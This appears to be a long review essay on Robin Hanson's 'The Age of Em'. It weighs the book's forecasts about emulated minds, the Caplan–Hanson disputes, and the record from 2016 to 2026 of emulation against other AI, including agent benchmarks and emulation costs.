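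### Fifteen kilometres and morning larks

Some of the book's conclusions follow much more firmly than others, and one of the firmest concerns distance. Two ems can meet comfortably in virtual reality if signals travel between them faster than they can react. Even at the speed of light, a signal takes a ten-thousandth of a second to go 15 kilometres and back, which a kilo-em, running a thousand times faster than a human, experiences as a tenth of a second. That is about the fastest human reaction time, so Hanson puts the limit for kilo-ems at 15 kilometres. An em running a million times faster than a human could comfortably meet only others within 15 metres.

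Signal delay matters for Hanson's prediction that ems will live in a few enormous cities. In Bet On It's *Hanson's Predictions*, Caplan, an economist and colleague of Hanson's, asked why virtual beings would have social reasons to live near each other. Hanson pointed to the delay. Virtual reality makes remote work nearly as good as meeting in person, but for fast ems it does so only at short distances.

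The limit depends on em speed, however, and Hanson's reasons for expecting kilo-ems are less well established than the speed of light. One reason is that a career should fit within one doubling of the economy, so that workers needn't retrain halfway through. With monthly doublings, a kilo-em has 83 subjective years for its career. If the economy took a year to double, an em at only 80 times human speed would have about as long, and it could meet others nearly 190 kilometres away.

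The book's psychology is much less well supported. Hanson assumes employers will copy the most productive people, so he looks up which traits go with productivity today and expects ems to have them. These traits include being married, religious, smart, conscientious, extraverted and a morning person.

Even a weak correlation between a trait and productivity could matter because the selection is so strong. Choosing 1,000 people out of eight billion means taking one in eight million. On a bell curve, that is about five standard deviations above the average. If a trait's correlation with productivity is only 0.2, the chosen people should average about one standard deviation above normal on that trait. But this assumes the correlation is the same at the extreme as it is among ordinary workers, where researchers measure it. Hanson says that the middle of a distribution is easier to predict than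 its tails. He says this to explain why biological humans, on the edge of em society, are hard to forecast, but his ems come from the far tail of humanity. Some of the correlations may also depend on how people work today. For example, early risers may do well because offices open in the morning, but virtual offices could open at any hour.

Hanson calls many of his conclusions weak guesses. Slate Star Codex quotes his overall estimate that the analysis will usefully inform at least 30 percent of future situations if his key assumptions hold, and at least 10 percent unconditionally. Taken as exact, these figures imply about a one in three chance that the assumptions hold, supposing the analysis is useless if they don't. Both numbers would be hard to check, because people would disagree about what counts as useful.

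### Caplan's robots

Caplan wrote that the book's reasoning "simply isn't very rigorous". In his view, Hanson claims to avoid the philosophy of mind but tacitly treats ems as just as human as anyone else. His evidence is that the book hardly discusses biological humans. In a later Econlib post, he estimated that they get about 2 percent of it. Hanson replied in *Caplan on Age of Em*, on his blog Overcoming Bias, that this was a complaint about language and emphasis. He said that avoiding the usual words for people would have made the book unreadable, and that very little happens to humans during such a short era. I think Hanson is right that most of the forecasts don't depend on the philosophy.

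 An em that worked and competed as a person does would push wages down whether or not it was conscious.

Caplan's point about selection is a stronger objection. He asked why employers who can choose anyone wouldn't copy the most "robot-like" people, humble workaholics with hardly any personal life. In another post, on Econlib (2016), he added that the whole analysis depends on which people get emulated and that no standard academic theory covers this. He said that if he was right about who would be chosen, at least 90 percent of the book's details were wrong.

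Hanson challenged Caplan to check five random pages. Caplan picked 23 quotations and lowered his estimate of how much of the book was wrong to 80 percent. In Overcoming Bias' *Caplan Audits Age of Em*, Hanson set four of the quotations aside, two because he thought Caplan had misread them, one because the dispute was over a word, and one because Caplan said he couldn't judge it. Caplan had accepted seven of the other 19, which left 12 he judged wrong, or 63 percent. He had rejected six of those 12 because of the robot-like premise, and without it Hanson put the error rate at 31 percent. That figure counts all six disputed claims as correct. Leaving them out gives six wrong out of 13, or 46 percent. Because there were no ems to check the claims against, the exercise measured how far the two economists agreed.

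Hanson replied that the most productive people he knows are nothing like robots. None of the dozens of articles he had used on worker productivity claimed that robot-like workers or tortured slaves do best in modern jobs. Alexander similarly worried that employers would use drugs and brain tweaks to remove every thought except those about the current task. In *Alexander on Age of Em*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson argued that a wandering mind notices hidden problems, and that love and sex can help people form and maintain relationships.

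Caplan also expected ems to be slaves. He suggested on Econlib (2016) that an owner could make a few dozen copies of an em, give them life-or-death incentives to see what they can achieve, and then punish any other copy that did worse. Hanson answered that threats of pain seem to help only with routine physical work. He also argued that owning a worker brings little profit when a free worker earns barely more than its upkeep.

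Caplan's best response was that free workers quit if an employer hurts them, so studies of free workers can't show what would motivate an em that can't leave. This is a gap in Hanson's evidence. When Hanson tried to fill it with a quick review of research on slavery, Hansen (2016), in *Robin Hanson on Slavery*, found some of his statements "simply wrong" and others open to dispute. Anyone who borrows the consensus of a dozen fields runs that risk. But Caplan's evidence is no better. According to Overcoming Bias' *Caplan Debate Status*, he conceded that Soviet and Nazi slaves were normally unproductive, and he cited no research showing that ems would be robot-like.

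### A hundred generations in a year

The speed of ems weakens some of the book's comparisons. Hanson hopes that ems will let humans keep their wealth, much as workers today don't rob retirees, because both groups rely on the same laws and financial systems. Caplan replied that ems live through millennia in one human year. He calculated that even if each generation of ems had only a 0.5 percent chance of seizing human property, the chance per human year would be around 40 percent.

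His figure requires 100 generations a year. For a kilo-em, a calendar year contains only 40 generations of 25 years, which gives about 18 percent. That is still far more than most people would accept for their savings. Hanson said he had offered only "a reasonable hope" and could say little about what happens after the first year or two.

Baum (2017), in *The Social Science of Computerized Brains*, welcomed the use of social science but found some of the extrapolation strained. For example, the book cites a news article about the size of Amazon's data centres to support its claim that ems would gain from living close together. Baum also noticed that the book's ems are fond of prediction markets, which Hanson has promoted for years. Hanson reasons that stronger competition will favour more efficient institutions. Alexander thought this a dangerous assumption for a forecaster, citing a prediction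 made in 1900 as an example.

### Strawberries as large as apples

The political scientist Musgrave (2016), in *Robin Hanson, The Age of Em [Review]* points out that all our evidence about how societies behave comes from the past, though he thinks the future deserves more study than it gets. Hanson argues that forecasting can work. He cites a study of a thousand technology forecasts, which did better than chance even 10 to 25 years ahead. He also cites a 1967 book by Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener, which a later assessment scored as 80 percent correct on computers and communication and 50 percent correct on other technology. His longest-range example is the engineer John Watkins, who in 1900 predicted what life would be like a century later.

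Alexander judged only eight of Watkins's 28 predictions even somewhat correct. Watkins foresaw telephones that could call anywhere in the world and cameras that could send pictures across it. He also expected strawberries as large as apples and an alphabet without C, X and Q. The last prediction is another example of the efficiency argument, since Watkins assumed that people would drop the letters because they were redundant. Alexander added that the other successes covered only 10 to 30 years and were mostly simple numerical estimates, whereas Hanson describes a whole society, down to its swear words. In his published reply to the review, Hanson defends the usefulness of human minds and the value of em lives but does not address this point.

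Later research has not settled the matter. Luke Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, found it hard to learn much from old forecasts of ten years or more, because many were too vague to score and few came with probabilities. Philip Tetlock and colleagues (2023) had better material, because they had collected experts' probabilities in 1988 and 1997 for events up to 25 years away. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to national borders. Both questions concern slow changes in a familiar world, so even the specialists' success is weak evidence about forecasts for a society of ems.

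## Emulation or other AI first: the record from 2016 to 2026

Hanson's forecast of em society is hard to check without ems, but his forecast that emulation will come before other AI can be compared with the ten years of progress since the book came out. In his summary of the book, he predicts that when ems arrive, other AI will be "less than halfway to human level abilities". This is a stronger claim than saying only that ems will come first. If other AI were 95 percent of the way to human level when ems arrived, ems might dominate the labour market for only a few weeks, and the society in the book would not have time to form.

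### Twenty years of progress

The claim rests on a small survey. Hanson asked researchers who had spent at least 20 years in a subfield of AI how far it had come in that time, as a share of the whole distance from where it stood 20 years earlier to human ability. His own answer in 2012, for the probability-related work he knew best, was 5 to 10 percent, with no noticeable acceleration. Most of the others said 10 percent or less. The rest is division:

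20 years ÷ 0.10 = 200 years

20 years ÷ 0.05 = 400 years

Hanson expected ems within about a century. At these rates, the typical AI subfield would cover another 25 to 50 percent of the distance to human-level ability in that time, which at the fast end would put it slightly past halfway. He added that a broadly capable AI needs human-level ability in most subfields, which would take longer.

AI Impacts' *Hanson AI Expert Survey* (2014) lists the answers, which came from about 15 people between 2012 and 2017. Hanson asked experts he met, and one of them, Peter Norvig, gave his view after hearing Hanson speak. The answers vary widely. Claire Cardie put natural language processing, the study of how computers handle human language, at 20 percent. Two people said that software had already passed humans at constraint satisfaction, which covers problems such as timetabling. Thore Husfeldt put explanations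 that humans can understand at under 0.5 percent. Dividing by such small numbers makes the result very sensitive to small differences between answers. An answer of 1 percent gives 2,000 years and half a percent gives 4,000, but nobody could reliably tell the two percentages apart.

In AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* (2020), the median answer to Hanson's survey implies human-level AI in 2392, 372 years after 2020. An answer of 5 percent progress in 20 years, given in 2012, produces this figure, because the full distance would take 400 years, of which 20 had passed by 2012 and another 8 by 2020. The same method gives 36 years when applied to the answers of 107 machine-learning researchers whom AI Impacts had surveyed in 2016. Hanson pointed out that he had asked only people with long experience. Limiting the 2016 survey to researchers with at least 20 years in their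 field raises its figure to 142 years, but leaves only eight people.

Veterans may be better judges of how hard the problem is. But if progress has sped up, their averages include more of the slow early years. Sixty-seven percent of the 2016 respondents reported acceleration, as did four of the nine people who answered that question in Hanson's survey.

Alexander complained in his Slate Star Codex review that Hanson had passed over more formal surveys for an informal one that suited his views. Hanson gave his reason in AI Impacts' 2019 *Conversation with Robin Hanson*. When surveys ask researchers directly for a date, the answers depend on the wording. For example, researchers expect it to take about twice as long for most people to lose their jobs as for computers to be able to do nearly everything. Hanson put more trust in what people said about their own field's past. The effect of wording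 is a fair reason to doubt direct forecasts, but in the 2016 survey the direct question and Hanson's method gave the same median date, 2056. His estimate is therefore so long mainly because of whom he asked.

The calculation also assumes that progress is linear. Suppose someone invests $1,000 at 7 percent a year, hoping for $1 million. After 68 years the account holds about $100,000, a tenth of the goal. By Hanson's method the rest would take another 612 years, but it actually takes 34. The computing power a dollar buys, which is an input to AI research, had been growing in the same way, rising about tenfold every 7.7 years.

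Hanson could answer that the straight line already allows for this growth in hardware, since the growth has produced only steady progress. On that assumption, another 372 years of progress would require another 372 years of hardware growth, after which a dollar would buy 10^48 times as much computing. That is beyond physical limits and far more than evolution needed to produce human brains. The estimate therefore makes sense only if something other than hardware was limiting AI progress.

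The method has failed most clearly in the subfield of language. Cardie's 2013 estimate of 20 percent implies human-level ability in 2093, and Henry Kautz's 2016 estimate of 10 percent implies 2196. But the AI agents that now complete paid freelance projects grew out of that subfield.

### Would brain research help AI first?

Critics of the book also argued that work on emulation would produce other AI along the way. AI developers could borrow principles from the cell models long before anyone had a complete emulation, and they wouldn't need a scan or any particular person's memories.

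Hanson compared reading a brain's circuits to learning how to program by staring at another programmer's tangled, compiled code. He doubted that this could double the pace of AI research relative to other innovation. Even if it did, five of the ten economic doublings he expected in the em era would remain. This reply concerns AI research after ems exist, so for the period before, he needs his porting argument that engineers can copy a brain while understanding little of it. The fly model whose builders had to know what a circuit was for makes that argument harder to believe.

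The critics were right that other AI could get ahead of emulation, but it did so with little help from brain research. Language models learned from huge amounts of text, without a map of anyone's brain. By one rough calculation from 2026, spending an extra $100 million on emulation research would bring human-level AI forward by only about a day. More of the help has gone the other way, as when AI programs trace neurons in brain scans.

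### Two sets of dates

| Forecast | Technology | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Hanson's survey, extrapolated by AI Impacts | Other AI | 2392 |
| 2016 survey, researchers with 20 years in their field | Other AI | 2162 |
| 2016 survey, all researchers | Other AI | 2056 |
| Hanson, in the book | Emulation | within about a century |
| Anders Sandberg, co-author of the 2008 roadmap | Emulation | 2064 (median) |
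| Schons, in 2026 | Emulation | late 2040s, or 20 to 50 years later |

If Sandberg's date for emulation is right, ems would arrive about a century before other AI according to the veterans' answers, but eight years after it according to the full 2016 survey. A reader in 2016 could reasonably have believed either, but only the veterans' answers or Hanson's own survey allowed for a long em era.

### From a long lead to "a bit more likely"

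Hanson has often bet on his views. In *AI Boom Bet Offers*, Hanson (2014) bet $1,200 against $100 that labour's share of American income, then 58 percent, would not fall below 40 percent by 2025. He won that bet. He also offered 20-to-1 odds that computer and electronics hardware, 1.56 percent of the American economy in 2012, would not exceed 5 percent by 2025. Bets like these measure how much work machines have taken over, which can stay low for years after machines become able to do it.

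In a 2019 interview with AI Impacts, Hanson put human-level AI at least a century away, and perhaps several. He argued that most innovation consists of many small steps, so a field far from its goal will not suddenly reach it. He found AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, impressive but in line with the previous 70 years of computing. He said he might change his mind if he saw single innovations that greatly improved a system's performance. But his argument doesn't rule out many small steps coming quickly.

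Around the same time, Hanson became much more confident in the book, putting the chance that it would be a useful guide at 80 percent. The book had said only that it would inform at least 5 or 10 percent of future situations (Hanson and Alexander quote the figure differently). His new argument was that software's great advantage over people is fast-improving hardware. Ems would run on the same hardware, so they could take back jobs that humans had lost to software. He thought the book would still be relevant if ems earned only 10 percent of the world's income. This version of the argument requires a much smaller head start for ems than the book does, but it does require them to be cheap.

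In *When will computers be smarter than humans?*, Hanson gave 2150 as his median date for human-level AI and was "pretty sure" it would not come within thirty years. The Blaze published the article without a date, but he mentions GPT-3 and DALL-E as the systems then in the news, so he probably wrote it between 2021 and early 2023. He recalled leaving graduate school for AI research in 1983 because of dramatic demonstrations, and said that similar ones had appeared every decade since 1950. He guessed that emulation was "a bit more likely" than AI based on language models to reach human level first.

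That is very different from the claim in the book. If the odds are nearly even, there is little reason to expect other AI to be less than halfway when ems arrive. Hanson also compared emulation only with language models, so a third kind of AI could still arrive before either. In his 2023 essay on AI risk, he allowed that the AI behind the next growth mode might take "more alien forms".

Hanson also has a bet with Matthew Barnett about the order. In *Will Robin Hanson win his bet against Matthew Barnett*, Barnett asked users of the forecasting site Metaculus whether ems would come before "de novo AGI", meaning general AI that people build from scratch. In about September 2024, the 71 forecasters gave Hanson a 3 percent chance of winning. Their forecasts covered only which comes first, and the book also needs a wide gap between the two. Forecasters on the same site gave him a 1 percent chance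 of winning another bet, that GPT models would earn less than $1 billion from customers before 2025.

Hanson has not dropped the subject. In 2026 Hanson gave a talk with the book's title at a Foresight Institute event in Puerto Rico.

### Freelance work and research work in 2026

The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents given real paid freelance projects produce work at least as good as a human professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in *Remote Labor Index* (October 2025), the best agent succeeded on 2.5 percent of the projects. Anthropic reported 41.3 percent for Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026).

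The newer figure is less than half, but Hanson's claim is about how good other AI will be when ems arrive. If we applied his linear method to this index, AI would reach 100 percent in about 20 months. That would be a poor forecast, since the remaining projects may be the hardest, but it shows how much the method depends on the years chosen. Freelance projects also leave out physical work and jobs that involve working with the same colleagues for months.

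Epoch AI found larger gaps in another test, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026). It gave six recent models tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand. No model met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 percent of that standard and Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent. Two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble identifying the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work.

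These are the faults of a mediocre researcher, while no emulation can yet reproduce a worm's full range of behaviour. Even Schons's most optimistic date for a human emulation is about twenty years away. Ems could come first only if other AI nearly stopped improving soon and stayed below human level until then.

### What carries over to other AI

If other AI comes first, some of the book may still describe the resulting economy. Caplan wrote in a 2016 Econlib post that Hanson greatly overstates the difference between an em economy and one run by other AI. Caplan is right about the conclusions that depend only on workers being cheap and copyable.

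Fast growth is one of the conclusions that carry over to other kinds of AI. In his article for The Blaze, Hanson applies the factory argument to any human-level AI that costs no more to rent than a human worker, and expects the economy to double every few months. The argument that copying pushes wages towards the cost of hardware carries over too, except that a program's income goes to its owner, whereas an em might earn a wage.

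Several of the book's smaller ideas, such as shared training costs and spurs (copies made for a single task), apply to any software worker. Hanson also describes a "safe", a sealed computer in which copies of two negotiators share their secrets. The computer outputs only one bit, so each side can learn whether it would agree with the other without learning why. This requires software that can be copied and sealed off, but the software doesn't have to be an emulation of a human.

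The book's predictions about distance apply only partly to other kinds of AI. The speed of light delays communication for all software, but the 15-kilometre limit for kilo-ems comes from human reaction times, and a program that can do other work while it waits for a reply has less need to be nearby.

Most of the book's predictions about psychology and family life depend on ems having human minds. Hanson expects ems to work in tasks of about an hour because people tire, and to retire after a few subjective centuries because old brains become inflexible. He expects most wages to go to 1,000 clans, each made up of copies of one person, with the copies trusting one another more than twins do. Language models don't tire as people do, and their makers replace them within months. The predictions that ems will be married and religious and will rise early come from research on human workers, and nobody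 has shown that this research applies to language models.

In the same article, Hanson accepts that the new economy would depend a lot on which kind of AI it contains, and writes that the em world has much more of what most people would count as human value.

### Could ems still matter if they come second?

Human-level AI would probably speed up work on emulation, but some steps would still be slow. Lab-grown neurons take one to three months to mature, preparing a brain for scanning takes weeks, and researchers would want to test the whole process on a mouse first. A human emulation would probably take at least another year, and could take much longer. In an economy that doubled every few months, other AI would by then have had several doublings to take over the work.

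The first ems would also be expensive. A detailed model of a brain's synapses takes up three to five petabytes, enough to fill the memory of at least 37,000 Nvidia H100 chips. Even if engineers fit it on 20,000 chips, one em running at human speed would cost $40,000 an hour at $2 per chip per hour, about 200 times as much as a senior professional. On the slower of the price trends in the 2008 roadmap, falling hardware prices would close that gap in about 15 years. But other AI would get cheaper too, and a language model can already write a 2,000-word memo for a few cents.

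Kilo-ems, which run at 1,000 times human speed, are even further off. The model has to update its neurons every tenth of a millisecond of brain time, so a kilo-em would have only a ten-thousandth of a millisecond for each step. A message between chips takes about ten times that long. Today's networked chips would probably manage only about five times human speed, though Hanson assumes hardware designed for emulation, which might avoid the problem.

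At these prices ems could not compete for ordinary work, so Hanson's argument that they would take back jobs from software fails. They might still be useful for jobs that need a particular person. People might want copies of someone they trust to supervise powerful AI, or a working example of human values to study. Living people can already do much of this far more cheaply and without a destructive brain scan. The copy would have to be very accurate, because small chemical changes in the brain can alter personality and judgement. An em with slightly wrong rules for how its synapses change might think like someone on strong medication, and so lack the judgement it was copied for.
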